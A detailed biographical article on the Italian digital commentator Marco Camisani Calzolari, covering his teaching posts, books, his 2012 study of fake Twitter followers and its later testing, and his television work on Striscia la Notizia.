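# Marco Camisani Calzolari: career in digital communication, television and public advice

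## Education, internet businesses and first teaching posts, to 2012

Marco Camisani Calzolari, born in Milan in March 1969, is an Italian and British internet entrepreneur, university lecturer, author and television commentator who explains digital technology to a general audience. Italian viewers know him from *Striscia la Notizia*, a satirical news programme on the private channel Canale 5 whose correspondents report on scams and public grievances. Abroad, he is known mostly for a 2012 study that tried to estimate how many of the Twitter followers of well-known companies were bots, or accounts run by software. The Italian government appointed him in 2023 and again in 2026 to the expert committees that help draft its national strategy on artificial intelligence.

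Much of the published information about his early career comes from short biographies that he or an agent wrote for a speaker agency, a podcast or a bookseller. These are good evidence of what he claims, but they don't confirm it, even when several pages repeat the same text. The figures also vary. His profile on Clarity, a site where entrepreneurs sell advice by telephone, puts him in the internet sector from 1994. AbeBooks' author page, *Marco Camisani Calzolari*, credits him with 35 years in the digital world, a total he wouldn't reach until 2029 if he started in 1994. The page mentions his place on an AI committee, so it dates from 2023 or later, which would put his start between 1988 and 1991. "The digital world" may include earlier work with computers, but this can't be checked without a starting year or a first job.

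His academic titles vary between sources. A contract professor (*professore a contratto*) is a lecturer whom an Italian university hires to teach a course for a fixed period, outside its permanent staff. English has no settled equivalent. For the same post at IULM, a private university in Milan, Clarity uses "Contract Professor", while eSkills for Jobs' *Marco Camisani Calzolari*, a profile on the Italian site of a digital-skills campaign, uses "Teaching Professor". Champions Speakers, an agency that books him for events, uses "Adjunct Professor" for the IULM post and "Contract Professor" for his job at the University of Milan in the same sentence, as if the two were different ranks. They were probably the same kind of job. He taught courses at both universities, but none of these titles implies a permanent chair.

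Neither the supplied biographies nor the company records name a degree or a place of study.

### Internet work from 1994 and the first television programmes

The Clarity and eSkills for Jobs profiles and the episode notes of Industry Angel (2016), a business podcast that interviewed Camisani Calzolari, all give 1994 as the starting date, though they share so much wording that they probably go back to one original. That is early for an Italian internet business. In a book he co-wrote in 2008, he recalled that until about 2000 few companies published on the web, and that doing so required knowing HTML, the language of web pages, and something about graphics and animation. Those skills were therefore marketable in 1994.

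It is unclear what he sold and to whom. eSkills for Jobs describes him as a serial entrepreneur from 1994 onwards. Both that profile and Clarity's credit him with several successful companies serving businesses and consumers, but name none of them. Industry Angel names three ventures, Megashouts.org, Livepetitions.org and Speakage.co.uk, but gives no dates, customers or outcomes. They could be products of the London company he set up in 2009, or could date from after 2012.

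No company from the fifteen years between 1994 and 2009 can be tied to him by name. This is weak evidence that he had none, since small firms of the 1990s left little trace online. But his claim that his companies were successful needs independent evidence, and no accounts, sale or named client supports it.

Biographies disagree on whether Camisani Calzolari worked first in television or on the internet. The agency Champions Speakers says he started as a host for various Italian television and radio stations and then moved into teaching, and it doesn't mention his internet businesses of the 1990s. The two early programmes with dates both came well after 1994. He presented *MisterWeb* on LA7, a private Italian channel, in 2001 and 2002, and hosted a talk show called *Digitalk* in 2004. These dates also come from later biographical accounts, and little else about either programme is on record.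 If the 1994 date for his internet work is right, he worked on the internet before he went on television, and the agency has the order backwards.

### Courses at the University of Milan and IULM

He began his university teaching at the University of Milan, where he taught digital marketing and communication techniques in degree courses and master's programmes. At IULM he taught Corporate Communication and Digital Languages in the faculty of communication, public relations and advertising. The biographies agree on what he taught but give different years.

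| Biography | University of Milan | IULM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 2007–2010 | 2010–2013 |
| eSkills for Jobs | 2005–2010 | 2010–2013 |
| Champions Speakers | from 2007 | from 2007 |

2007 is the safer starting date for Camisani Calzolari's teaching at the University of Milan. Only eSkills for Jobs gives 2005, in a text that is otherwise similar to Clarity's. He may have given occasional lessons there before he had his own course, which would explain both dates, but that is a guess.

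The IULM dates matter more, because he signed the Twitter study as a teacher there in June 2012. Some published accounts place him at IULM from 2007 to 2010, which would make that title two years out of date. The signature and the age of the biographies both favour 2010 to 2013. The text shared by Clarity and eSkills for Jobs lists *Il Mondo Digitale* (2013) but not *Pronto Soccorso Digitale* (2015), so it probably dates from between the two, when the IULM job was recent. The Champions Speakers page mentions a company he founded in 2025, so it was written or updated much later. The agency's list puts two Milan teaching jobs on one line under one year, which could easily be a slip made so long afterwards.

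The wrong dates, 2007–2010, are the ones Clarity lists for the University of Milan, so somebody probably attached one university's years to the other.

The signature confirms only a single month. The 2010 start and 2013 end still depend on his own account, and an IULM course list from 2008 with his name on it would put those dates in doubt.

### *Impresa 4.0*

Camisani Calzolari's first book, *Impresa 4.0: marketing e comunicazione digitale a 4 direzioni* ("Enterprise 4.0: digital marketing and communication in four directions"), came out in 2008, while he was teaching at the University of Milan. Sardegna Cultura's library record lists a 269-page volume published in Turin. Franco Giacomazzi is the first author and Camisani Calzolari the second. eSkills for Jobs credits Giacomazzi, but Clarity and Industry Angel list the book without mentioning him. The "4.0" seems to refer to the four directions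 in the subtitle rather than to "Industry 4.0", a label for factory automation that became common some years later.

The problem the book addresses is one of sorting. By 2008 a marketing manager faced blogs, wikis, social networks, video sites and shared bookmarks, all under the loose heading of "Web 2.0", with no obvious way to decide which of them were of any use. In the fourth chapter, *Le quattro direzioni* (2008), Giacomazzi and Camisani Calzolari start from nine circuits of communication between a company, its staff, its market and its other stakeholders. They group the company with its staff as "inside" and everyone else as "outside", and the nine circuits reduce to four directions:

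- Inside-out: from the company to people outside it.
- Inside-inside: within the company.
- Outside-outside: among the people outside, for instance between one customer and another.
- Outside-in: from people outside to the company.

The book classifies each exchange by who starts it. If the company addresses the public first, the exchange is inside-out, whatever the public does next. Many tools work in more than one direction, and the book lists each under its main use.

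In the chapter, Giacomazzi and Camisani Calzolari argue that managers should understand the tools because, on the new web, technical details change what a message means. The same words mean different things in a blog comment, a text message and a statement on the company's own site. Their example is a blog comment that links to another blog. Blogging software of the time had a function called trackback, which told the second blog's owner about the link almost immediately. A critical comment with a link therefore reaches its target and may call for a quick reply, and a writer who knows this has included the link deliberately. A manager who doesn't know about trackback will misread such a comment, or will post one without realising that the other blog's owner will be notified.

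Their main practical conclusion from this is that digital culture has to grow inside a company and spread to managers in every department, and so can't be outsourced. They compare leaving an outside agency to do all the work of understanding the web to not knowing the difference between a telephone and a television because both are means of communication. As an example of what goes wrong, they cite Second Life, an online virtual world where many companies opened a space in 2007 because other companies were doing so, without understanding what it was. Others started blogs and social-network pages with no strategy and no plan for running them. They still recommend specialist support when a manager matches tools to needs, but they expect companies to need web agencies less often, since a firm could now open a blog or put a video on YouTube by signing up.

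The case also rests on cost, since shared calendars, internet telephony and online text editors were often free and gave small firms a standard of organisation that only medium-sized and large ones had been able to afford. The web also suited niche products, which television advertising reached badly. They compare television advertising to trawling at sea and the web to fishing a stream with a rod. Customers were already talking to one another online, whether or not the company joined in, so even the least digital manager had a reason to learn.

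The chapter offers little evidence. It names no company that lost money on Second Life, contains no measurements and gives no support for its warning that slow firms risk disappearing. Sorting tools into the four directions helps a manager see what a tool is for, but not which one to buy, and Giacomazzi and Camisani Calzolari concede that the answer depends on the individual case. The point about details is better, because a reader can test it on any platform. The chapter also counts joining online conversations, influencing their content and helping to raise or lower their tone among the normal tasks of marketing. It assumes that all the participants are people, which looks odd in view of what Camisani Calzolari did next.

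### Britain and the London companies

Published accounts of his life date his move to Britain to 2008, but the earliest British record of him fits that date poorly. Companies House's *Company Overview for DIGITALGROUND LIMITED (07046044)*, an entry in the UK's official company register, shows that he became a director of Digitalground Limited on 16 October 2009. It lists him as an Italian living in Italy, with a correspondence address in Milan. It gives his occupation as "None", which is hard to reconcile with his teaching, though the personal details in the register come from the people who file them.

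He resigned on 1 September 2010, and Andrea Cavalieri, an Italian company director living in England, took over the same day. Camisani Calzolari returned when Cavalieri left on 1 October 2011. Companies House lists Camisani Calzolari as British and resident in England for this second term, but the appointment is still active, so those details may reflect later updates. The company records support residence in Britain only from about 2011 or 2012, though he could have moved in 2008 and kept a Milan address for paperwork. Digitalground's products or services are not documented.

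He continued to work in Italy, and a fixed-term course at IULM didn't require him to live in Milan. eSkills for Jobs lists undated advisory work from these years or shortly after. He took part in the Digital Advisory Group, promoted by the consultancy McKinsey and the American Chamber of Commerce, sat on a tourism innovation board set up by the Italian tourism ministry, and advised the Veneto region on its digital agenda. He also started two initiatives, "Digital Citizens" and "Digitalia". In Britain, according to the same source, he mentored aspiring entrepreneurs for the government's trade and investment department. None of this has independent confirmation, but the list shows that he was presenting himself as an adviser to public bodies about a decade before his appointment to the first AI committee.

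The second London company is better documented and was shorter-lived. Companies House's *Company Overview for DIGITAL EVALUATIONS LIMITED (08116123)* gives its incorporation date as 22 June 2012 and lists its business as "other information technology service activities", a catch-all category. The Twitter study was first released two weeks before the company existed, so accounts that say he published it through Digital Evaluations can't be right about that release, although he may have used the firm for the work that followed.

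Camisani Calzolari was the only director to stay beyond the first day. Companies House lists two others, the consultant Barbara Kahan and the Italian entrepreneur Matteo Flora, who both joined and resigned on 22 June. Kahan's brief term suggests she was an agent who set up companies and handed them over. There is no stated reason for Flora's. The company's last annual return was made up to 1 May 2013, and it was dissolved on 7 October 2014. It is not known whether the company ever had a paying client.

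## The 2012 study of fake Twitter followers

Camisani Calzolari's *Analysis of Twitter followers of leading international companies* is a ten-page paper dated 8 June 2012. It starts by describing how companies compared their follower totals with their competitors' and treated a large total as a sign of success. Some had bought followers, directly or through intermediaries, to keep up. A market had grown up to supply fake followers, which are accounts created, often in bulk, to inflate another account's total.

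### Sample and scoring

On 20 May 2012 Camisani Calzolari picked 39 company accounts, leaving out celebrities and media companies. Thirteen were international companies' accounts that ranked among the thousand most followed in the world, six belonged to international companies in Italy and twenty to Italian companies. All had at least 10,000 followers. The Fool, a firm that made forensic software for analysing online behaviour, supplied a program that randomly sampled 10,000 followers of each account and scored them.

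The program checked each follower for 22 signs of human behaviour. Twenty of them earned one human point each. Some of these concerned the profile, such as a name, picture, address, biography or web link. Others concerned the account's standing, such as having at least 30 followers or a place on another user's list, and the rest concerned what it posted and from which device. An account earned two points if another user had retweeted one of its posts, and three if it logged in through different clients (apps or devices).

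A missing sign usually costs one bot point. Using the website, an iPhone, an Android phone, Foursquare, Instagram or different clients can only help an account, though, and costs nothing when absent. There is also one sign of a bot, which is using Twitter only through its API, the interface for other programs. That is worth one bot point if true and one human point if false. The program then compares the human total, H, with the bot total, B:

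- Human: H > B
- Uncertain: B − 4 < H ≤ B
- Bot: H ≤ B − 4

Protected accounts, whose owners hide their posts from strangers, get no verdict.

A hypothetical account with a name, picture, address and biography has 20 followers and follows 500 accounts. It has written ten posts on the website, which include punctuation and more than just links. These traits earn seven human points, and not depending on the API earns an eighth. The account also gets ten bot points: three for having too few followers, too few posts and too low a ratio of followers to accounts followed, and seven for lacking a web link, a location, a hashtag, a mention of another user, a place on a list, a favourite and a retweet. With two more bot points than human points, it is classed as "uncertain". Adding a hashtag would bring both scores to nine, which is still "uncertain". Adding a mention as well would give it ten human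 points and eight bot points, making it "human".

The scoring can classify a real person as a bot. Someone who fills in the whole profile, including a web link, follows a few dozen companies and reads their posts without ever writing one gets 11 bot points and at most 7 human points if hardly anybody follows them back.

### Results and the argument from differences

The shares of probable bots ranged from 2.39% to 45.99%. In this selection, protected and uncertain accounts make up the remainder of each row.

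| Account | Followers | Bots | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DellOutlet | 1,520,302 | 45.99% | 30.29% |
| IKEAITALIA | 119,736 | 45.92% | 29.92% |
| Treccani | 84,921 | 44.67% | 34.72% |
| WholeFoods | 2,565,369 | 44.33% | 43.01% |
| CocaCola | 548,512 | 13.13% | 58.45% |
| Starbucks | 2,529,115 | 6.88% | 67.04% |
| PomodoroMutti | 15,501 | 2.39% | 90.69% |

Camisani Calzolari argued that the spread supported his method, because an imprecise algorithm would have given similar results for every brand. The differences are certainly too big to be chance, since a random sample of 10,000 is accurate to about one percentage point either way, and DellOutlet and Starbucks are 39 points apart. But this shows only that the algorithm measures something that varies between brands, not that it detects bots precisely. A program that counted followers without a profile picture would also give different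 totals for different brands.

The bot score most likely measures inactivity. Accounts that don't post score badly, and by the paper's own figures, only 140 million of Twitter's 500 million users had posted in the previous 30 days. DellOutlet advertised refurbished computers, so many people may have followed it for the offers without any interest in posting. Among the Italian companies, four of the five accounts with the highest bot shares belong to publishers and booksellers (Treccani, Mondadori and two of Feltrinelli's), all between 39% and 45%. Similar audiences explain this more easily than separate purchases of fakes in nearly the same proportion, although one agency working for several of them could have produced the same pattern.

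Camisani Calzolari acknowledged that nobody can tell a fake follower from a real one for certain, and that other researchers might choose different parameters and get different results. He described the suspicious accounts in the abstract as probable bots, "or at least inactive users". He was more confident in his conclusion. He called the parameters very conservative there, which is fair in so far as several signs can only count towards classing an account as human. He also said the algorithm works well, but he hadn't tested it on accounts he already knew to be real or fake.

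Camisani Calzolari put his data online, with usernames hidden, so that others could reanalyse it. The files gave each follower's total of human and bot points but not the individual signs that earned those points. Another researcher could change the cut-offs, but would have had to collect the profiles again to change the weights.

### Coverage abroad

Foreign reports mostly kept the percentages and simplified the rest. In the *Scientific American* podcast *Companies Inflate Their Twitter Follow Numbers*, Larry Greenemeier said that marketers had probably created nearly half of Dell Outlet's followers. The paper doesn't claim that about any particular company. HuffPost UK's *Bots Swamp Real Twitter Followers Of Many Large Companies, Study Finds* was more careful in quoting the caveat about certainty and noting that nobody had accused the companies of wrongdoing, but it also printed Coca-Cola's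 share of bots as 116%. In the trade press, The Holmes Report's *nobody cares how many friends you have* admitted that its writer had no way to judge whether the algorithm was sound.

Dell denied buying followers. Richard Binhammer, its social media relations manager, said that the company didn't control who followed its accounts, that paying for followers was against its policy, and that no tool for spotting bots was fully accurate. According to the marketing information service WARC, citing the *Financial Times*, Camisani Calzolari said that companies had handed their social networks over to web agencies, and that some agencies had taken short cuts to impress clients who knew nothing about it. This explanation fits the warning against outsourcing in his 2008 book, but his data can't support it because a follower's score doesn't show who paid for the follower.

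A few years later, City A.M.'s *Top of the Bots* still cited his headline figure of 46%, alongside Twitter's admission that 23 million accounts, about 8.5% of its users, were automated. The two figures are compatible because his is the highest result for a single brand, while Twitter's is a share of all its users.

### Beppe Grillo and other politicians

In July 2012 Camisani Calzolari turned to politics and analysed the Twitter followers of Beppe Grillo, a comedian and blogger who led the Five Star Movement. The movement had done well in local elections that May and was preparing for its first parliamentary election. According to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, he sampled 20,000 followers and estimated that 327,373 of about 600,000, or 54.5%, were probably fake and 27.4% were human. Another 11.6% were uncertain and 6.3% were protected. He said politicians needed numbers to display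 their strength because a show of support attracts more of it. He repeated his June caveats about his choice of parameters and about inactive users.

Grillo called the accusations "entirely false" and said he was considering legal action, according to the *Telegraph*'s report, *Human or 'bot'?* (2012). There is no sign that he took any. On Facebook he dismissed the claims and, as Blitz Quotidiano reported, referred readers to an article by Paolo Bottazzini in the online newspaper Linkiesta. Bottazzini argued that the work should not be called scientific research because Camisani Calzolari had given no reasons for his criteria for separating humans from bots.

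Linkiesta's *Wanna count fake Twitter followers?*, a piece in English, made a different criticism based on the Turing test, in which a person converses with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. The writer argued that only a human can make that judgement, so an algorithm can't reliably make it for Twitter followers. That standard is too strict, because a detector can be useful without conversing with accounts, as long as it is right often enough on those whose nature is known.

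The blogger Gianluca Neri, who writes as Macchianera, made the stronger objection that anyone can buy followers for someone else's account, so even a correct count of fakes wouldn't show that the account's owner had cheated. On 21 July, the day after the story reached the newspapers, somebody bought 13,000 followers for Grillo's account, and the buyer was very unlikely to have been Grillo. Neri also estimated that about 20% of all Twitter accounts were fake, mostly ordinary spam.

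Camisani Calzolari responded by tightening the rule. An account now had to trail by nine points instead of four before he called it a bot, though he also published a ranking at four so that the other politicians got the same treatment as Grillo. Blitz Quotidiano gave the stricter results, from data that he collected between 22 and 24 July:

| Politician | Followers | Probable bots |
| --- | --- | --- |
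| Beppe Grillo | 637,372 | 43.1% |
| Antonio Di Pietro | 122,873 | 33% |
| Nichi Vendola | 212,937 | 31.6% |
| Pier Luigi Bersani | 126,372 | 31% |
| Roberto Maroni | 2,487 | 24.8% |
| Pier Ferdinando Casini | 62,252 | 21.7% |
| Matteo Renzi | 128,454 | 18.2% |
| Corrado Passera | 136 | 16.18% |
| Angelino Alfano | 29,942 | 13.5% |
| Gianfranco Fini | 18,388 | 11.5% |
| Ignazio La Russa | 3,645 | 8% |
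| Enrico Letta | 12,625 | 6.5% |

Grillo stayed on top, and most of the accounts that had counted as bots at four points still counted at nine. Those accounts had very little in them, but they weren't necessarily fake, because under the June rules a silent reader with only a name and a picture would fail the stricter test too. Passera's 16.18% comes to 22 accounts out of 136. It is hard to imagine anybody paying for so few followers, so the method evidently found "bots" that nobody had a reason to buy.

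Raising the cut-off for bots should only have moved accounts from "bot" to "uncertain", but Grillo's human share also fell, from 27.4% to 24%. That means around 12,000 fewer humans, even though his total was growing. With samples of 20,000, chance can't explain the drop. Either Camisani Calzolari changed more than the one cut-off, or the program produced different results on different days. Linkiesta had raised the second possibility, arguing that Twitter malfunctioned too often for anyone to project a total from data collected over a short period.

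The press also argued about silent followers. Massimiliano Parente, in the newspaper *Il Giornale*, observed that Grillo's posts drew few replies or retweets for an audience of that size. Selvaggia Lucarelli, with 92,000 followers, got twice as many interactions per post. Parente concluded that a dormant follower was probably a fake one. Blitz Quotidiano answered that famous people attract casual users, who click "follow" and then disappear. The second explanation is at least as good, and counting points can't show which is right. Six years later, the newspaper *La Repubblica* ran its own census of politicians' followers. Boing Boing's *A census of leading Italian politicians' Twitter followings* (2018) reports that the census counted bots separately from "zombies", the accounts of apparently real people who had since left Twitter.

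### A test on followers bought for the purpose

A group at the Italian National Research Council in Pisa was the first to run the algorithm on accounts of known origin. The work appeared in a technical report, *A Fake Follower Story* (2014), and then in a journal article, *Fame for sale* (2015), both by Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues. In April 2013 the group ordered 3,000 followers from three online sellers, at $13 to $19 per thousand, and ended up with 3,351 usable accounts because two sellers delivered extra. For comparison, they collected 1,950 accounts of real people. Of these, 469 belonged to volunteers who had passed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software. The other 1,481 had posted about the 2013 Italian election, and two sociologists had checked them by hand.

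The algorithm recognised 1,936 of the 1,950 real people and called only three of them bots. Of the 3,351 fakes, it called 2,889 human, 185 bots and 277 neutral, the testers' word for "uncertain". Cresci and colleagues then ran it on a balanced set of 1,950 real and 1,950 fake accounts. They left 163 neutral verdicts out of the calculation and reported three standard measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The algorithm was right about 111 fakes and 1,936 humans out of 3,737 accounts, which gives 0.548. Tossing a coin would give about 0.5.
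- Precision is the share of accounts flagged as fake that really are fake. It flagged 114, and 111 of them were fake, which gives 0.974.
- Recall is the share of fakes that the algorithm catches. It caught 111 and called 1,687 human, which gives 0.062.

The 2014 report gives a precision of 0.534 and a recall of 0.998 for almost the same result because it calculates both with humans as the class to find.

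The algorithm probably failed because bought followers had the features it rewarded. It counted an address as a sign of a human, but in the balanced set 83% of the fakes gave one, compared with 67% of the real people. About 94% of the fakes also met the rule on different clients, as the testers applied it, and so earned three human points, the most that any rule awarded. Having 30 followers, having 50 posts and mentioning another user each worked well individually, but the algorithm gave them no more weight than a profile picture. Cresci and colleagues called the algorithm "too naive" for the task. However, they reused several of its signs, such as the web link and the number of followers, in classifiers that learned their own weights and identified more than 95% of the original accounts correctly, which also answers the objection from the Turing test.

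Most of the accounts behind DellOutlet's 46% score in 2012 must have been either cruder fakes than those sold a year later or real people who had become inactive. If the fakes of 2012 had been like those sold in 2013, a brand whose followers were all bought would have scored about 6%, and buying such followers would have lowered DellOutlet's score. The 6% recall therefore can't mean that the 2012 percentages were far too low and the real number of fakes many times higher.

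The high precision doesn't settle the question, because the test included few silent readers, the people most likely to have counted as bots in 2012. The real people in the test were unusually active, as volunteers for a research project or as voters arguing about an election, and the sociologists' group excluded anyone without a biography or picture. Silent readers were common. When the testers later drew accounts at random, more than 70% hadn't posted in the previous three months. The bought accounts were also a limited sample, as Cresci and colleagues acknowledged, because they came from three sellers that were easy to find with a search engine.

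The scoring in the test also differs from that of the June 2012 study. The testers worked from Camisani Calzolari's August 2012 report on the followers of Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, the US presidential candidates that year.

| Trait | Bot points, June 2012 | Bot points in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses only the API | 1 | 2 |
| Never retweeted | 1 | 2 |
| No different clients | 0 | 1 |
| No geolocation | 1 | 0 |

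The testers also mention no human point for an account that doesn't rely on the API. Camisani Calzolari may have revised the rules over the summer. The invented account above, with 8 human and 10 bot points in June, would get 7 and 11 in the test, on the border between neutral and bot. The later scoring is harsher on idle accounts like that one, so the June version would probably have caught even fewer of the bought followers. Camisani Calzolari doesn't seem to have published a reply to either paper.

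## Television, university teaching and books, 2012–2026

According to Champions Speakers, Camisani Calzolari became a digital expert on RTL 102.5, a private national radio station in Italy, in 2012, the year of the Twitter study. Other biographical accounts say he appeared on the station's morning news programme until 2017, in 100 episodes. They describe the slot as weekly, but 100 episodes over about five years is one every two or three weeks.

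From 2014 to 2017, according to the same accounts, he presented "Digital First Aid" on *Uno Mattina*, the breakfast programme of the national public channel Rai 1. The agency omits this from its list of his jobs. A headline of 5 December 2014 on the news site PrimaPress describes him teaching digital literacy on television, which fits the starting year.

Champions Speakers also lists him as a strategic adviser to Atlantia, an Italian infrastructure group, from 2016, and says he then returned to the media as a correspondent for *Striscia la Notizia*. However, he had never left the media if the radio and Rai dates are right.

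### *Striscia la Notizia*

The agency says he started on *Striscia* in 2017, the year his work for RTL and Rai ended. Its dates for his teaching at IULM are unreliable, so the 2017 date needs confirmation from another source. The programme's website had a page for him as a correspondent by December 2021, which confirms the job but not the year he started.

Antonio Ricci created *Striscia* as a mock news bulletin, with dancers, a two-metre red puppet called the Gabibbo and a golden tapir that its correspondents presented to embarrassed public figures. It also investigated false disability claims and restaurants that cheated their customers. One of its famous targets was the "belly-melting" product of Wanna Marchi, a television saleswoman. Valeria Braghieri argues in her il Giornale article *Striscia* (2026) that Ricci understood that Italians have little trust in institutions but endless trust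 in a neighbour who exposes a cheat.

This work extended naturally to online fraud. The AI Speakers Agency, another firm that takes bookings for Camisani Calzolari, lists his subjects on *Striscia* as cybersecurity, online scams and disinformation. As the programme's digital correspondent, he had to explain technical tricks to people who might fall for them that week. A breakfast programme offers the same kind of help, but *Striscia* also ran reports that named and chased the culprits.

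The programme also made fakes of its own. On 23 September 2019 it showed a deepfake (a video in which AI software imitates a real person's face or voice) of Matteo Renzi, a former prime minister who had just left the Democratic Party. The video looked like off-air footage and showed him making fun of the party's leader, the serving prime minister and the president of the republic. Blitz Quotidiano remarked that an inattentive viewer could have thought it was really Renzi.

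Italy's privacy authority later sanctioned R.T.I., Mediaset's broadcasting company, over deepfakes of the journalist Enrico Mentana, according to the OECD's *Italian Privacy Authority Sanctions Broadcaster for AI Deepfake Videos of Journalist* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents. The authority found that *Striscia* had manipulated Mentana's image and voice without consent, in breach of rules on privacy, transparency and data protection, and it prohibited further use of his data in this way. The monitor's summary is AI-generated, so the authority's decision would be the better source for the legal details.

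Although these fakes were part of the programme's satire and not of Camisani Calzolari's segment, they were awkward alongside his warnings about disinformation. Regular viewers of *Striscia* expect a joke, but someone who sees the clip on a phone, outside the programme, lacks that context. A clear label wouldn't solve the other problem raised by Mentana's case, because a person can object to the use of his face and voice even when every viewer knows the video is fake.

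### The end of the programme

*Striscia* was no longer running in late 2026, so his segment had ended too. In its last season the programme lost its regular evening slot and broadcast only five specials, according to il Giornale. On 28 July 2026, Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Striscia la Notizia verso la cancellazione* reported that the programme was heading for cancellation, that its social media accounts were inactive and that its staff were on leave.

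That week, Il Giornale described the halt to the website and social accounts as mainly a way to save money over the summer, and left open whether the programme would return. By 18 August, Desideri (2026) had reported in *Striscia La Notizia, quel che resta di un'epoca televisiva* that *Striscia* had lost its place in Canale 5's schedule and was closing after 38 years.

In December, Troisi (2026), in *"Striscia" la vendetta!*, treated the closure as something that had already happened. Because Ricci's company had made the programme under contract to Mediaset, R.T.I.'s own technicians moved to other studios, while outside workers on seasonal or freelance contracts lost their jobs. Troisi attributes the closure to the success of *La ruota della fortuna*, the Italian *Wheel of Fortune*, whose advertising revenue made the old satirical programme an unnecessary expense. Braghieri points to an earlier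 change, arguing that the correspondent with a microphone had less to offer once anyone could film a grievance on a smartphone and post it online.

Her argument applies less well to Camisani Calzolari's subjects, because filming with a phone can expose an illegal car park but not explain how a fraudulent message works. If the commercial explanation for the closure is right, his segment would have ended however useful it was. The date of his last appearance is uncertain, and it may have come well before the closure because the final season had only five specials. Biographies that still describe him as the programme's digital correspondent are out of date.

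### University teaching after IULM

Camisani Calzolari continued to work with universities throughout his television years. In some positions he taught his own course, while others were research affiliations or guest lectures. The titles and dates below come from supplied biographies and later accounts based on them.

| Institution | Position | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brunel University London | Affiliated Practitioner Researcher, Centre for Culture Media & Regulation | After the Twitter study |
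| LCA Business School | Lecturer in Digital Communication | After Brunel |
| University of Milan | Lecturer in Interactive Digital Communication | After his British posts |
| University of Pavia | Professor in Communication and Business | Around 2017 |
| European University of Rome | Adjunct Professor of Digital Communication | 2017–2023 |
| Imperial College London | Guest Lecturer, Executive MBA | From 2018 |
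| Università Vita-Salute San Raffaele, Milan | Adjunct Professor of Cyber-Humanities; scientific coordinator of a master's course | From 2024 |

The Brunel title comes from Clarity. It describes a link between a research centre and someone who works in the field, and doesn't imply that he taught a course. The Pavia title comes from Champions Speakers, which uses one loose description for several Italian universities. A website for one of Pavia's communication degrees has a biography of him filed under July 2017, which suggests that he was involved there at about that time, though a department may post a biography for a single talk as well as for a course.

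He was probably a contract professor again at the European University of Rome, where he spent six years, his longest recorded stay at any university. Some accounts also call him "Chair" in Digital Communication there and in Cyber-Humanities at San Raffaele. The title probably translates the Italian *titolare*, the person responsible for a course. A *titolare* can be a contract professor, whereas the holder of a chair at a British university is a full professor.

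Imperial was a smaller commitment, since a guest lecturer teaches one or more sessions of a programme that other people run. The agency doesn't give the number of sessions or their subject, and the 2018 start date doesn't show that he has lectured there every year since. University College London's School of Management lists a case study about him by Paolo Taticchi and Melina Corvaglia-Charrey, *Marco Camisani-Calzolari: The Digital Renaissance Man*.

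Medical students can take Cyber-Humanities as an elective at San Raffaele, a private university best known for medicine. According to the AI Speakers Agency, Camisani Calzolari's work as professor of the subject concerns how AI changes behaviour, decision-making and the structure of society. Doctors have practical reasons to study this, because a doctor who receives a diagnosis from a computer has to decide how far to trust it and how to explain it to a patient who may already have consulted a chatbot.

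He is also the scientific coordinator of San Raffaele's *master* in science and health communication. In Italy, a *master* is a specialised postgraduate programme, separate from an ordinary master's degree.

### Books from 2012 to 2018

Camisani Calzolari published *Escape from Facebook* in 2012, the year he examined companies' followers on Twitter. Clarity lists it with *Impresa 4.0*, his 2008 book on digital marketing, and gives the publisher as Pearson / Financial Times, which probably applies to both books but could apply only to *Impresa 4.0*. Mondadori, one of Italy's largest publishers, released *Il mondo digitale* ("The digital world") in 2013.

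*Pronto Soccorso Digitale* (2015) shares its name with his segment on *Uno Mattina*, which had started the year before. The book offered digital first aid to businesses, while the segment was for people watching television at breakfast. Both audiences had grown since 2008. In *Impresa 4.0*, he and Giacomazzi had written for managers who were deciding whether to use the web. By 2015 most firms were already online, and the phrase "first aid" suggests help for those that had run into problems.

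*The Fake News Bible* came out in 2018, a year after he joined *Striscia*, where disinformation was one of his subjects. The book returned to a problem from his Twitter study, which is that someone can fake the signs people use to decide whether to trust a follower count or a news story. In the Twitter study, he had tried to have a program make that judgement, with poor results. The book, written for the general public, leaves it to readers, who can also consider where a story came from and whether anyone else has confirmed it.

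### Cyberhumanism

*Cyberhumanism* (2023) named the position he now presents as his own. AbeBooks' author page calls him a "Cyberhumanist" and a "digital philosopher", and describes his mission as making the digital world easier to understand and use, so that technology is "a tool in the hands of man and not vice versa". On this view, people need to understand their technology to stay in charge of it.

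In his earlier work *Impresa 4.0*, Camisani Calzolari warned managers against outsourcing. Cyberhumanism extends that warning to everyone. More is at stake with AI, because people can now hand over writing a letter or choosing between two job applicants, as well as running a website.

In New York in November 2026, Camisani Calzolari told the Italian news agency Italpress that he uses AI and recommends it, but with every precaution. He worries that enthusiasm will make people careless. Italpress headlined its article *Con l'IA è facile entusiasmarsi, ma serve prudenza* (2026), which means "With AI it's easy to get excited, but you need prudence".

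This philosophy is weakest in assuming that people who understand a technology can control it. Understanding helps against online fraud, because somebody who knows that a bank never asks for a password by text message can ignore such a message. But a social network user may know that software chooses posts to keep people scrolling and still be unable to change how it chooses them. The same is true of a patient whose hospital uses an AI system, or a job applicant whose prospective employer does. Their control depends on what the company allows and what the law requires, so public education can only provide part of it.

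Camisani Calzolari's lectures also address issues beyond individual users. Champions Speakers advertises a talk on how AI affects elections and the credibility of institutions, and on the tension between innovation and democratic accountability. In another talk, he argues that most cybersecurity failures are failures of communication. This is plausible for fraud that deceives employees, which training can help prevent, but less so for attacks that exploit software flaws, which require repairs to the software. The agency's outline gives no figures for how many failures are of each kind, so "most" is his judgement.

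One agency credits him with more than 500 speeches. Another, the AI Speakers Agency, lists one at the UK Parliament "for the House of Lords", on AI and democracy, and one at the United Nations in New York, on the risks of AI for minorities. The Lords don't invite outside speakers to address their ordinary sittings, so the parliamentary speech was probably given at an event in one of Parliament's meeting rooms. Both agencies' pages date from 2025 or later, and neither mentions a book after *Cyberhumanism*.

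### EthicsProfile

In 2025 Camisani Calzolari founded EthicsProfile. Champions Speakers lists him as its founder and chief executive and calls it "a personal and ethical AI system". Both agencies say, in almost the same words, that it aims to make AI more human by letting users control how the system thinks, responds and decides. The wording probably came from Camisani Calzolari.

That is a promise about what the system will do for its users. Neither agency gives a release date or price, or names a customer or the AI model the system runs on. Their descriptions show that he founded the venture and what he wants from it, but not that the public can use it or that it works.

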